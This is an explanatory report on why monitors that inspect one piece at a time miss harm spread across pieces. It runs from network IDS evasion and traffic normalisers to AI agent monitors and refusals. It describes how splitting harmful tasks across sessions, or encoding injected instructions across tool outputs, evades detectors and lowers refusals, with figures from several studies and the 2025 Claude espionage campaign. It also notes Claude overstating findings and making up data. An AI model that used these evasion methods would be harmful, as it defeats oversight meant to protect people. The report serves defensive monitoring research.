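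Suppose a computer sends 2,400 bytes of data in three fragments of 800 bytes. Their offsets, in units of eight bytes, are 0, 100 and 200, and a flag marks the third as the last. If that fragment arrives first, the receiving computer can calculate that the data is 2,400 bytes long and that the first 1,600 bytes are missing. If the rest don't arrive within 60 seconds, it discards the fragments it has.

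The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) similarly divides longer items, such as web pages, into numbered segments, and the sender resends any that get lost.

A network intrusion detection system reads a copy of this traffic, often to look for patterns from known attacks. A pattern may start in one packet and end in the next, just as a hostile passage can cross the boundary between two chunks of a document. The system therefore has to reassemble the traffic before searching it.

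In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham showed in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* that attackers could deceive or disable all four popular intrusion detection systems they tested. The systems examined a copy of the traffic, which doesn't contain enough information to determine what the receiving computer will do with it, so better patterns for recognizing attacks could not fix the problem.

### Three sources of ambiguity

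Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, identify three reasons why a monitor and a recipient may interpret the same traffic differently.

One problem is that the monitor's analysis may be incomplete. For example, the monitor might not reassemble fragments at all, or might do so correctly only when they arrive in order. None of the four products in the 1998 tests reassembled fragments correctly. Developers can fix this problem with enough care.

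Receiving computers also behave differently from one another, because internet standards don't always specify what to do in unusual cases. Suppose two overlapping fragments of a shop's returns policy contain different text for the same few bytes, "30 days" in one and "90 days" in the other. Some operating systems keep whichever version arrived first, while others choose according to the fragments' positions. A monitor can't determine which text the recipient will read without information about the recipient's operating system.

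The monitor also may not be able to tell which packets reach the recipient. It is usually some distance away, so the network may drop a packet after the monitor has copied it. The monitor's copy of the data then includes a packet the recipient never received.

Better analysis can't resolve the last two problems, because the missing information isn't in the traffic. The monitor could raise an alarm whenever it finds an ambiguity, but networks also produce strange traffic when no one is attacking them, including repeated segments with inconsistent data. Many of the alarms would be false, and even a correct one would show only that some kind of attack might be under way.

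Handley and colleagues considered several other solutions. One was to install a monitor on every computer, where it could read the data after reassembly. This would remove the ambiguity but give up the main advantage of network monitoring, that a few monitors can cheaply cover a whole site. Another was to keep a database of every computer and route on the site, but the monitor would then need a model of every variant of every operating system and application.

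A monitor could also follow every possible interpretation, which works if there are only a few. In Telnet, an old program for logging in to a remote computer, the monitor may be unable to determine whether the Backspace or the Delete key erases a character. It can keep two versions of what the user typed, and one of them will be right however long the user types. But new packets can keep adding ambiguities. Ten ambiguities with two possible readings each produce 1,024 versions, and thirty produce more than a billion.

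### Removing the ambiguity

Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normaliser, a device in the traffic's path that rewrites packets before they reach the monitor or the recipient. When fragments overlap, the normaliser reassembles the packet and keeps only one version of the overlapping bytes. If the rebuilt packet is too large for the internal network, the normaliser splits it again without any overlap.

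In the returns policy example, the normaliser might keep "30 days". It doesn't need to identify which version the sender intended or which operating system the recipient uses, because the monitor and the recipient now get the same text. Like CaMeL, the normaliser gives protection without having to recognise an attack.

The researchers went through the packet headers field by field to find as many ambiguities as possible. For each field, they asked which values computers might interpret differently, how a normaliser could prevent this, and how the change would affect legitimate traffic. They found more than 70 possible normalisations. They recommend making every correction that is known to be safe, even if it stops no known attack. For instance, the normaliser sets padding bytes to zero, although recipients ignore them.

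### The costs of a normaliser

A normaliser has to store fragments until it can rebuild the packet, so an attacker could try to fill its memory with fragments of packets that are never completed. Handley and colleagues propose limiting the memory for fragments and deleting the oldest ones when it is full. This does little harm to honest traffic, because the Internet Protocol never guarantees that a packet will arrive.

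TCP connections are harder to manage because they can stay open for a long time, and the normaliser must store data that the recipient hasn't yet acknowledged. When memory runs low, it can drop connections that seem to be making no progress. It can also wait for a computer inside the site to respond before storing information about a new connection. Some honest users will still get slower service or lose their connections.

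If a monitor that only receives copies of traffic runs out of memory, the traffic continues without inspection, which engineers call failing open. A normaliser sits in the path of the traffic, so it can fail closed by blocking traffic it can't process. But an attacker who can overload it may then be able to cut off a site's legitimate connections.

In the researchers' tests, their program processed about 100,000 packets a second, copying them from one part of a PC's memory to another. They estimated that this was fast enough for a link carrying 100 megabits a second in each direction. A more demanding stress test used small fragments in scrambled order. As the scrambling increased, the number of incomplete packets in memory rose from 70 to 335 and the speed fell by about half. Overloading the processor delays traffic but doesn't let ambiguous packets through.

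Some normalisations also interfere with legitimate uses of the network. Every packet has a limit on the number of links it can cross. Raising a low limit helps ensure that the packet reaches the recipient, but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that uses low limits to map a route. Another normalisation slows fast long-distance connections. Handley and colleagues leave these choices to each site, but warn that people often underestimate the long-term value of keeping protocols working as intended.

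Restarts cause another problem, known as a cold start. A monitor that restarts may lose its records of open connections, including settings the two computers agreed at the start. A strict normaliser might then cut off legitimate connections because it has no record of how they began. Operators occasionally have to restart to update settings or recover memory, and the longer a connection stays open, the more likely it is to span a restart.

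### Overlaps in current standards and products

Later Internet standards were meant to remove some of the ambiguity at its source. *Handling of Overlapping IPv6 Fragments* (Krishnan, 2009) prohibited senders from creating overlapping fragments. A recipient that detected an overlap had to discard the whole packet, including fragments that had not yet arrived.

A correction listed in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012) removed the requirement to discard future fragments. Michal (2020), answering a question about the Linux kernel, explained that the requirement would have been too complicated, would have exposed computers to overload attacks, and could have caused them to drop legitimate new fragments. Under the 2017 standard, the recipient discards the fragments it has already received and may make an exception for exact duplicates. In *IP Fragmentation Considered Fragile*, Bonica, Baker and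 colleagues (2020) propose alternatives to fragmentation itself.

The older IPv4 and TCP standards still allow overlaps and don't specify how to resolve them. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) compares how three widely used monitors and four families of operating systems handle them. Two pieces can overlap in nine ways. With four operating system families, that gives 36 combinations for each protocol. The table shows the share of combinations in which the monitor and the recipient reassembled the data differently.

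| Monitor | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 11% | 17% | 3% |
| Suricata | 22% | 25% | 3% |
| Zeek | 25% | 78% | 31% |

Sometimes the monitor reads data that the recipient ignores. This difference can cause false alarms or otherwise interfere with the monitor, even if it doesn't let an attacker hide anything from it. All of Snort's differences on IPv4 and IPv6 were of this kind.

Snort and Suricata let operators specify the operating system of each computer they protect, while Zeek applies the same reassembly rules to all of them. The first approach is a limited version of the database that Handley and colleagues thought might be an immense task to build, and it has proved hard to keep up to date. The rules in Snort and Suricata come from tests published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they reassemble IPv4 fragments. Aubard and colleagues also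 found that every operating system they tested still reassembled some overlapping IPv6 fragments that it should have discarded.

A monitor that handles every pair of pieces correctly may still fail with three. In the follow-up study *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), Snort and Suricata matched recent versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD on every TCP overlap between two pieces. With three pieces, only Snort and Windows still matched in every case.

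Snort can avoid some of these disagreements by acting as a normaliser. According to Cisco's *ストリーム TCPインスペクタ*, a Japanese guide to Snort's TCP settings, Snort can sit in the traffic path and rewrite the data so that overlaps always resolve to the first copy it received, whichever copy the recipient would have kept.

Current monitors still have to limit the memory they use for reassembly. The sample settings in Suricata's documentation allow 32 megabytes for fragments and 256 megabytes for rebuilding TCP streams. Suricata discards incomplete packets after 60 seconds and reassembles only the first megabyte of a stream. At a full megabyte each, 256 connections would fill the stream memory. Suricata also inspects much of the reassembled data in chunks, and it varies their size at random to make the boundaries less predictable.

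The operator also has to decide what happens when the memory is full. According to Suricata's *Exception Policies*, the default in most such cases is to block traffic if Suricata sits in the traffic's path, and to carry on if it only receives copies. Versions before 7.0 ignored the problem by default. However, a specific setting overrides the general one, and the sample settings for fragments and TCP streams use "ignore".

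### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI systems is that a monitor should inspect what the recipient will assemble. The detectors in Liu's study that cut off long texts don't do this, because the model they protect may read the whole document. The equivalent of a normaliser would be software that gives the model only the text the detector has read.

The results with three overlapping pieces suggest that an AI monitor could do well in tests on tasks divided into two parts and still fail on tasks divided into three.

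An AI monitor's memory also limits which attacks it can detect. A stateful monitor can't predict which harmless-looking fragments will matter later, or how soon. A limit of 60 seconds works for packets because their fragments normally arrive close together. The sham supplier's invoices arrived over several months, so a monitor that deleted payment records after a week would never have had enough of them to detect a pattern. A monitor that keeps evidence only within one session starts with none each time a user opens a new one.

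### Packets have assembly rules and plans don't

The comparison is weaker for deciding which pieces belong together. Fragments of a packet have matching addresses and identification numbers, and their offsets determine their order. The sham supplier's invoices have no such labels apart from the supplier's name, and nothing on the last invoice shows that the set is complete.

Trying every combination isn't practical either. If a company makes 1,000 payments, there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 of them. The monitor therefore needs some basis for linking pieces, such as a shared supplier or purpose. If it covers many AI users, it must also determine which accounts are working together.

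A computer that receives packets is also more predictable than a person with a plan. It reassembles them by fixed rules, which a monitor can apply too if it is programmed with them. Someone who collects answers from several AI sessions can combine them in any order and add information from elsewhere, without using any system that the monitor can observe. An AI agent can change its plan based on what it finds, so even its original plan may not show how the pieces will fit together.

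Reassembly doesn't always make harm visible, even on a network. Handley and colleagues limited their work to the protocols that carry data, because a monitor can't track the state of every application that uses them. Suricata doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can rebuild an encrypted stream perfectly and still be unable to read its contents. A monitor checking a human or AI plan may be able to read all the pieces and still need them in another form, such as payments added up by supplier instead of listed by date.

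IPv6 can prohibit overlapping fragments because honest senders don't need to create them. But people have many good reasons to divide their work into parts or return to the same task several times. A company that blocked every payment that could be part of a split purchase would also block legitimate regular payments, such as those to its cleaning firm.

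## When must a checker that sees one piece at a time fail?

A reviewer who sees the sham supplier's invoices one at a time will miss the fraud, however careful the reviewer is. Hu and Wang express this limit mathematically and call it the observability boundary. A monitor can catch harmful activity only if the material it sees looks different from that of harmless activity. If the pieces of a harmful whole look like pieces of ordinary work, a better detector won't help, and the monitor has to look at different material.

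### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

An observation view is a function *v* that maps a fragment *x* to *v*(*x*), the part and form of *x* that the monitor reads. If *x* is an invoice, *v*(*x*) might be the amount alone or the full text.

Local benignness combines two conditions, the first of which is that the harm exists only in the combination. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026), a paper on moderating online video, defines *S*(*x*) as 1 if *x* is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A video meets the condition if every component has *S* = 0 but some combination of two or more components has *S* = 1. This depends on how the moderator divides the video into components. If the harm comes from pairing a harmless picture with a harmless soundtrack, a moderator who checks picture and sound separately will miss it, but one who watches ten-second clips with the sound on may catch it.

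Hu and Wang add the second condition, that the fragments look like ordinary traffic to the monitor. A fragment can be harmless and still stand out. For instance, if all the sham supplier's invoices had the same odd typeface, a reviewer could learn to stop them one at a time.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the first condition with everyday cases in which nobody hides anything. In one, a colleague asks an assistant to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, and the client record shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The booking is dangerous, but only the two pages together show this.

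The researchers wrote 150 such cases, each with a safe twin (here, a tub at 32 °C), and asked a language model whether it was safe to go ahead. When the model saw only the client record or only the session page, it objected about equally often to the harmful and safe versions. When it saw all the pages, it objected to the harmful version about 90 percentage points more often. Human annotators who saw one page at a time flagged 2 of 144 pages from the harmful versions and 3 of 144 from the safe ones.

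The session pages in the two versions differ, with one listing 40 °C and the other 32 °C. The model had no reason to object to 40 °C because most people can safely use a tub that warm. But when the researchers made it choose between proceeding and stopping, without letting it call the case unclear, it became somewhat more cautious about the hotter tub and similar items. A mathematical limit needs a more exact measure of how much the pages differ.

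### Measuring the difference

That measure is the total variation distance. Suppose an auditor has records of many honest payments and many payments to sham suppliers, and a monitor sees only whether each payment is small, medium or large.

| Payment | Honest payments | Sham payments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $3,000 | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| $3,000 to $5,000 | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
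| Over $5,000 | 20% | 15% | −5 points |

Let *B*(*o*) be the share of harmless fragments that look like *o* in the monitor's view, and *H*(*o*) the share of harmful ones. (A harmful fragment here means one that belongs to a harmful whole, even if it does no harm alone.) The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

TV(*B*, *H*) = ½ Σ |*H*(*o*) − *B*(*o*)|

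For the payments, the distance is half of 10 + 15 + 5 percentage points, or 0.15. A distance of 0 means that harmless and harmful fragments look the same on average, and a distance of 1 means that no harmless fragment looks like any harmful one.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the same distance through overlap. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each row, 40 + 30 + 15 = 85%, and the distance is the remaining 15%. Schnell studies software that tries to recognise AI-written text. Such software can be perfect only if no text that a person might write could also come from a machine.

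### The limit and its proof

Hu and Wang proved that for any monitor that judges single fragments,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(*B*, *H*).

For the proof, let *φ*(*o*) be the probability that the monitor flags a fragment that looks like *o*. This probability is 0 or 1 if the monitor follows a fixed rule, and can be between 0 and 1 if it decides partly at random.

1. The true positive rate is the sum of *φ*(*o*)*H*(*o*) over everything the monitor might see, and the false positive rate is the sum of *φ*(*o*)*B*(*o*).
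2. Subtracting one from the other gives the sum of *φ*(*o*)[*H*(*o*) − *B*(*o*)].
3. Rows where *H*(*o*) is smaller than *B*(*o*) can only reduce this sum. The other rows contribute most when *φ*(*o*) = 1. The sum therefore can't exceed the total of the positive differences.
4. Both columns add up to 100%, so the positive and negative differences cancel. The positive ones make up half of the total in the formula above, which is the total variation distance.

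In the payments example, the best monitor flags every medium payment. It catches 45% of sham payments and 30% of honest ones, a gap of 15 points. Flagging the large payments as well would raise the catch rate to 60% but the false positive rate to 50%.

The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so the limit applies to a list of keywords, an experienced auditor and any future AI model. Suppose the distance is 0.05 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor can then catch at most 6% of harmful fragments, or 60 out of 1,000. Flagging 1% of fragments at random would catch about 10.

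A monitor may not be able to catch even 6% of harmful fragments. It could get very close if 5% of them had a feature that never occurred in harmless fragments and the rest were indistinguishable from harmless ones. But in the payments example, where the distance is three times as large, no row contains only sham payments. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate could flag only one in thirty medium payments, and it would catch 1.5% of all sham payments.

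Total variation distance (TV) also limits other measures of performance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived the highest possible AUROC, which is ½ + TV − TV²/2, or about 0.55 when TV is 0.05. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of harmless cases passed. Balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + ½TV, which is 52.5% at the same distance. A monitor reaches this limit by flagging whatever is more common in harmful cases than in harmless ones.

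### What the limit does not rule out

A monitor that sees one fragment at a time must fail only when the fragments no longer carry recognisable traces of the harm. Splitting alone doesn't defeat it, because how well it can detect harm depends on how much harmful and harmless inputs differ in the fragments it sees.

The distance also depends on the harmless traffic. A $4,000 invoice stands out in a company that rarely pays more than $500, but looks ordinary in one that pays a cleaning firm $4,000 every month. Schnell similarly points out that lawyers, schoolchildren and novelists write differently, so a detector that separates one group's writing from one AI model's may fail with a different group or model. An operator therefore can't look up the distance for a new system, and both harmful and harmless work soon change.

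The limit also applies only to judgements of one fragment, and the fragments together can reveal much more. Schnell states this as a general rule for any classifier: "Changing the observation therefore changes the experiment." Suppose two apparently unrelated sham suppliers use the same bank account. A reviewer who sees one invoice sees an ordinary account number, so the distance between sham and honest invoices is zero. But if only one in 1,000 pairs of honest suppliers shares an account, the distance between sham pairs and honest pairs is 0.999. A reviewer who compares two invoices can therefore detect the sham without being any more skilled than one who reads them singly.

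Raising an alarm whenever any single fragment looks suspicious is a much weaker way to combine them. Hu and Wang showed that the catch rate for the whole record is at most the sum of all the fragments' false positive rates and distances. With three fragments, each with a 1% false positive rate and a distance of 0.05, the limit is 18%. If the distances were zero, the limit would be 3%, and every catch would be due to chance. Adding more fragments would increase both chance catches and false alarms, as with the chunks of a long document.

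With twenty fragments at a distance of 0.05, this sum exceeds 100% and no longer limits anything, because weak evidence can add up. The guarantee of failure is therefore strongest when there are few fragments or the distance is very close to zero.

A monitor that sees everything can also fail. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which studies groups of agents that coordinate while each looks harmless, applies the same formula to all the activity a defender can observe. If harmful and harmless streams of activity look the same, the monitor can do no better than guessing. The defender must then bring in new context (such as stronger proof of authorisation), let users see less, or accept that some harm will get through.

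### Plain splitting and local benignness in tests

Hu and Wang first tested a detector included in the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes it as a small classifier from ProtectAI that reads each tool output separately and stops the agent if it flags one. With plain splitting, the detector separated harmful from harmless fragments with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. When each fragment looked harmless on its own, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than chance. A monitor that related the fragments to one another scored 1.00.

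The first result, an AUROC of 0.82, is possible only if the distance is at least 0.4, so plain splitting left plenty of evidence. The drop to 0.50 is harder to interpret, because a detector can score at chance when there is nothing to find or when the detector is poor. ProtectAI's 2024 detector, the one used here, is poor on agents' tool outputs. In Liu's tests, it caught only 0.5% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate, far fewer than the best detector.

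Another of Hu and Wang's tests shows that a chance score can be misleading. A statistical monitor scored about 0.48, roughly chance, on one set of fragments, while a monitor that could recognize program code scored 1.00 on the same set. The fragments contained evidence that the first monitor didn't use. Hu and Wang report this and don't count those fragments as locally benign for every monitor.

They also compared three views in a controlled test with three fragments per case. The table shows AUROC for the plainest cases and the locally benign ones.

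| What the monitor examined | Plainest cases | Locally benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Visible paths from a data source to an action | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One fragment at a time | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.60 |
| The fragments in relation to each other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tracking the path of data is similar to what FIDES does with its labels. It works while the path is visible but gives no information after that.

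The perfect scores in the bottom row need some caution because the monitor followed a fixed rule that looked for a known sign linking the fragments. When the sign was unfamiliar, a rule of this kind scored 0.50. In a control where the fragments didn't combine into anything harmful, the combined view still scored 0.86, probably because of leftover differences in length. The bottom row is best read as proof that the evidence is in the relations between fragments, but a monitor in real use would have to find it without knowing the sign.

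Hu and Wang built one such monitor and trained it only on harmless traffic. It checked the joined fragments for code-like structure. Its average ranking score of 0.874 was good, but it caught only about a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

### Seeing every fragment was not enough

The obvious remedy for a checker that sees one piece at a time is to join the pieces. Hu and Wang tested this on 50 attacks against agents in which each piece looks benign on its own. They set each monitor's threshold to allow about 5% false positives.

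| Monitor | Saw all fragments? | Could decode them? | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors of single fragments or data paths | No | No | 0 of 50 |
| Search for code in the full record | Yes | No | 0 of 50 |
| Set of standard decoders | Yes | Only common formats | 0 of 50 |
| Language model asked to reconstruct the content | Yes | Had to guess | 6 of 50 |
| AgentDojo's detector on the full record | Yes | No | 10 of 50 |
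| Gate that knew the encoding family | Yes | Yes | 50 of 50 |

The monitors in the middle four rows had all the text but not in a form that showed the harm. A network monitor has the same problem with encrypted traffic. The result was similar when four models of different sizes ran the agents, and with a second published encoding.

The limit from the proof can't explain these failures. Decoding is a fixed operation on text the monitors already had, and processing an observation can never increase the total variation distance. Since the decoded records separated perfectly in the tests, the distance between the undecoded records must have been just as large. A monitor with the right knowledge could have told the undecoded records apart, but these monitors lacked it.

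The language model's answers support this explanation. When asked whether the fragments hid something, it answered yes for 76% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless records. That gap would be impossible if the full records looked the same. But an operator can't use a monitor that flags a third of harmless records. Hu and Wang scored the model's reconstructions instead of its yes-or-no answers. The reconstructions contained code-like guesses for harmless records too, so this method performed hardly better than chance.

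Ordinary information theory measures what a message contains, regardless of who reads it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes measuring information relative to what the observer can compute. By that measure, a calculation such as decoding can create information, because it lets a limited observer use something it couldn't use before. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message in French, which may contain a lot of information but has no value to readers who understand only English.

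A monitor can also fail because it has too little computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a filter much weaker than the model it protects can fail even when it reads the whole prompt.

### Why the successful gate is not a product

Hu and Wang supplied the gate that blocked all 50 attacks with the family of encodings to expect, which no operator can count on knowing. They use it as a diagnostic ceiling. It shows how well a monitor could do if someone had already found the right form, but not how to find that form.

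One of the study's other monitors was trained only on harmless traffic, so it needed neither knowledge of the encoding nor examples of attacks, but it could only rank cases, not reliably block them. Another learned from examples of attacks and separated new attacks perfectly in the tests, but an operator may not have suitable examples. No monitor in the study reliably blocked attacks without either knowledge of the encoding or examples of attacks.

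The main test was also easier because its harmless traffic contained no program code. When Hu and Wang added realistic workplace code, the search for code-like structure did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.09. It usually ranked the harmless programs as more suspicious than the attacks because they looked more like code. The gate still ranked every attack above the harmless programs, but many thresholds that had caused no false alarms before would now have flagged ordinary programming. An operator who chose a threshold using traffic without code could therefore block the company's own developers.

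### Having the evidence and using it

Xu's study divides a monitor's errors into three parts: an irreducible part set by the distance, a part due to missing knowledge, and a part due to evidence the monitor could have used but didn't. Harm that single fragments do not show belongs to the first part, and the undecoded records fit the second.

To measure the third, Xu built cases where the distance was known exactly. An assistant serves several customers, and a monitor reads one exchange in which the assistant states a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The exchange is a leak if the detail belongs to another customer. Xu drew both customers' details from the same pool and assigned them by a coin toss, so a single exchange contained no evidence of a leak and the distance was zero. Nine language models scored about 50% as monitors, the best possible result at that distance.

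Xu then made the leaks increasingly obvious, until the assistant was giving a blood group as a delivery address. The distance was now 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the nine models averaged only 60.9%. When Xu added a sentence telling seven of them to check whether the detail was the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference at a distance of zero.

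Xu also gave the monitors a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, to compare with the first. The models averaged 65.8% without a rule for comparing the runs and 90.0% with one. When Xu told them to imagine the second run and apply the same rule, they scored 50.4%. These models are older than the best of 2026, so the size of the gaps may have changed. But a better model can't improve the score for an imagined run, because a single exchange contains no information about what the second run would show.

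Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising harm and acting on it. When they asked DeepSeek models with reasoning turned on about the pages of a harmful booking, the models' answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of cases. When the same models made the bookings themselves, they completed 18% to 51% of the harmful ones. Proprietary models completed at most 3.6% of the harmful bookings, but three of the five configurations also left more than a third of the safe bookings unfinished.

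This supports using a separate overseer, at least with models that recognise harm but carry on with the task. An overseer that reads the same pages and only has to answer "Should this stop?" could catch many bookings that the agent would complete. It would also stop some safe ones, since the DeepSeek models objected to 9% to 15% of the safe twins.

### How far the results reach

The proof covers any kind of harm, but Hu and Wang's experiments cover a narrow range. Most cases had three fragments, and each attack took place within one episode of work. The tests don't show how the monitors would perform if the fragments were spread over months or several accounts.

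The harm was also always something like a program. A program has a recognisable structure and runs at a definite moment, so a gate can check for that structure at that moment. Instructions in ordinary language have neither. On one harmful instruction in plain language, the strict version of the monitor trained on harmless traffic scored 0.406, compared with 0.956 on code. Hu and Wang suggest that monitors for other kinds of harm may need to assemble plans, permissions or promises instead of programs.

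In the hot tub cases, a language model that saw all the pages could put the facts together even though they were written in ordinary language, because each page stated its fact openly and the model knew that a pregnant woman should avoid very hot water. Hu and Wang leave open the harder case, in which someone has hidden a harmful instruction in ordinary language and the monitor doesn't know what form to look for.

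## Has harm spread across pieces been observed?

Distributed harm has occurred in real use. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign, giving the models small tasks that each looked innocent. Researchers have since measured how much harder such misuse is to catch. They mostly used older monitors and artificial traffic.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

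According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

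Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the copies of Claude that did the work lacked the wider context, much like a sub-agent in multi-CaMeL. The hackers also lied to the model about what the work was for, so the case doesn't show how much the splitting alone achieved.

A later official account comes from a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified under oath that the hackers used many accounts for different parts of the attacks, and that these parts often seemed benign but together formed a malicious pattern.

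Graham also said that one of Anthropic's automated detection systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. Brown and colleagues describe this as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. An automated system had raised the first alarm, so splitting the activity into fragments had evidently not hidden everything.

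According to Anthropic's report, the campaign was detected because it was sustained. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, often several per second. A smaller or slower campaign might have taken longer to detect.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on Anthropic's report and press coverage in its letter inviting the company's chief executive to testify, so the letter isn't independent confirmation.

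It is also hard to tell how much the hackers needed Claude. Graham estimated, preliminarily, that one person using it could do the work of a ten-person team. But most of the intrusions failed, and the campaign used known techniques and mainly open-source tools. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its results. It seems to have mainly given them speed and scale rather than new abilities.

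### Other real cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had come to use agents that carry out attacks largely on their own. This doesn't mean that every attacker hid the purpose by splitting the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

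Distributed misuse also happens outside hacking. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) cite a report about people who used language models at each stage of applying for jobs under false identities. Help with a job application is an ordinary request, and a single conversation may not show that the applicant's identity is false.

Another example is the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a rival model. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges in three months through more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic attributed these exchanges to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. A single answer would be of little use to a rival, but the accounts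 averaged several hundred exchanges each per day, which made the campaign easy to notice.

These are all cases that somebody detected, so they can't show what share of distributed misuse goes unnoticed. To measure that, researchers need tests in which they know which activity is harmful.

### How much harder it is to catch

In a May 2026 study, Brown and colleagues gave AI agents difficult tasks from hacking contests and tested whether a standard monitor, the small model GPT-4.1 mini, could tell this activity from ordinary software work. The monitor caught nearly all attacks that agents carried out in steps within one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks spread over separate contexts. Agents also typically completed at least twice as many actions in distributed attacks before the monitor caught them. The monitor usually stopped one-conversation attacks while the agent was still gaining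 access, but agents could complete nearly the whole break-in when the attack was distributed.

Other studies measured whether the model doing the work refuses, which is a separate safeguard from a monitor. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents in a simulated workplace on 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying records or stealing data. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful goals, one involving a physical weapon and the other online fraud. The table compares their results with those of the two monitoring studies.

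| Study | What it measured | Comparison case | Divided misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Attacks the monitor caught | Nearly all, within one conversation | About 20% |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | AUROC of a detector reading single prompts | 0.71, for jailbreaks | 0.60 |
| Kothamasu and colleagues | Tasks refused, for six of the seven agents | 88.3% to 96.4%, given whole | 5.5% to 16.6% |
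| Isak and Dressman | Runs that achieved a harmful goal | 18.7%, in one request | 37.4% |

The refusals in the third row made a large difference to how many harmful tasks the agents completed. The same six agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when given them whole, but 42.7% to 68.3% when given them in pieces. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out the work, not refusals.

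Isak and Dressman also sent the pieces one after another in a single conversation, and 26% of runs succeeded. Dividing the request therefore raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points, and moving the pieces to separate sessions raised it by another 11. A run counted as a success if it achieved at least half of the items on a checklist, so 37.4% is not the share of runs that produced a finished weapon or fraud. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

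The tests also differ in where the harm ends up. In the simulated workplace, the agent changes the company's own systems, so the company could still find a falsified record there. In Isak and Dressman's tests, the attacker collects the results, and the provider has to reconstruct the whole from separate sessions.

Reviewers who see the combined result can still miss the harm. Isak and Dressman cite MOSAIC-Bench, a test in which coding agents introduced security flaws through a series of innocent-looking jobs. Language models that reviewed the resulting code approved about a quarter of the flawed changes.

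### Did the single requests look harmless?

A test of distributed harm is only informative if its fragments look acceptable alone. Kothamasu and colleagues checked this by giving each fragment, without the full task or the neighbouring fragments, to three safety classifiers that had not been used to create the tasks. Each classifier labelled about 97% of the fragments harmless. On a sample of 150, people agreed with the classifiers 95% to 99% of the time.

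The remaining 3% of fragments were flagged, and a task had six fragments on average. If the flags were independent, about 17% of six-fragment tasks would contain at least one flagged fragment. A monitor of single fragments might therefore stop some tasks, if the operator could tolerate its false alarms.

The fragments in the 2025 benchmark were less innocuous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of them and GPT-5 48%. Brown and colleagues also raised the AUROC of the detector, Llama Guard 3, from 0.60 to 0.76 for divided requests and from 0.71 to 0.89 for jailbreaks by training it on examples. By the formula in the previous section, an AUROC of 0.76 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.31, so the single prompts still contained considerable evidence.

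The detector's task was also unusually hard in one respect, because it had to separate two groups of similar technical questions. The harmless prompts came from another set of questions about dangerous subjects, which the models almost never refused. In ordinary use, most of a chatbot's traffic is about other subjects.

### How far the measurements reach

The researchers selected tasks that suited their tests. For the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology. They wanted questions that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models could answer if they did not refuse. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be divisible. These tests can measure how much protection is lost when a harmful task divides well, but not how many real harmful plans divide well.

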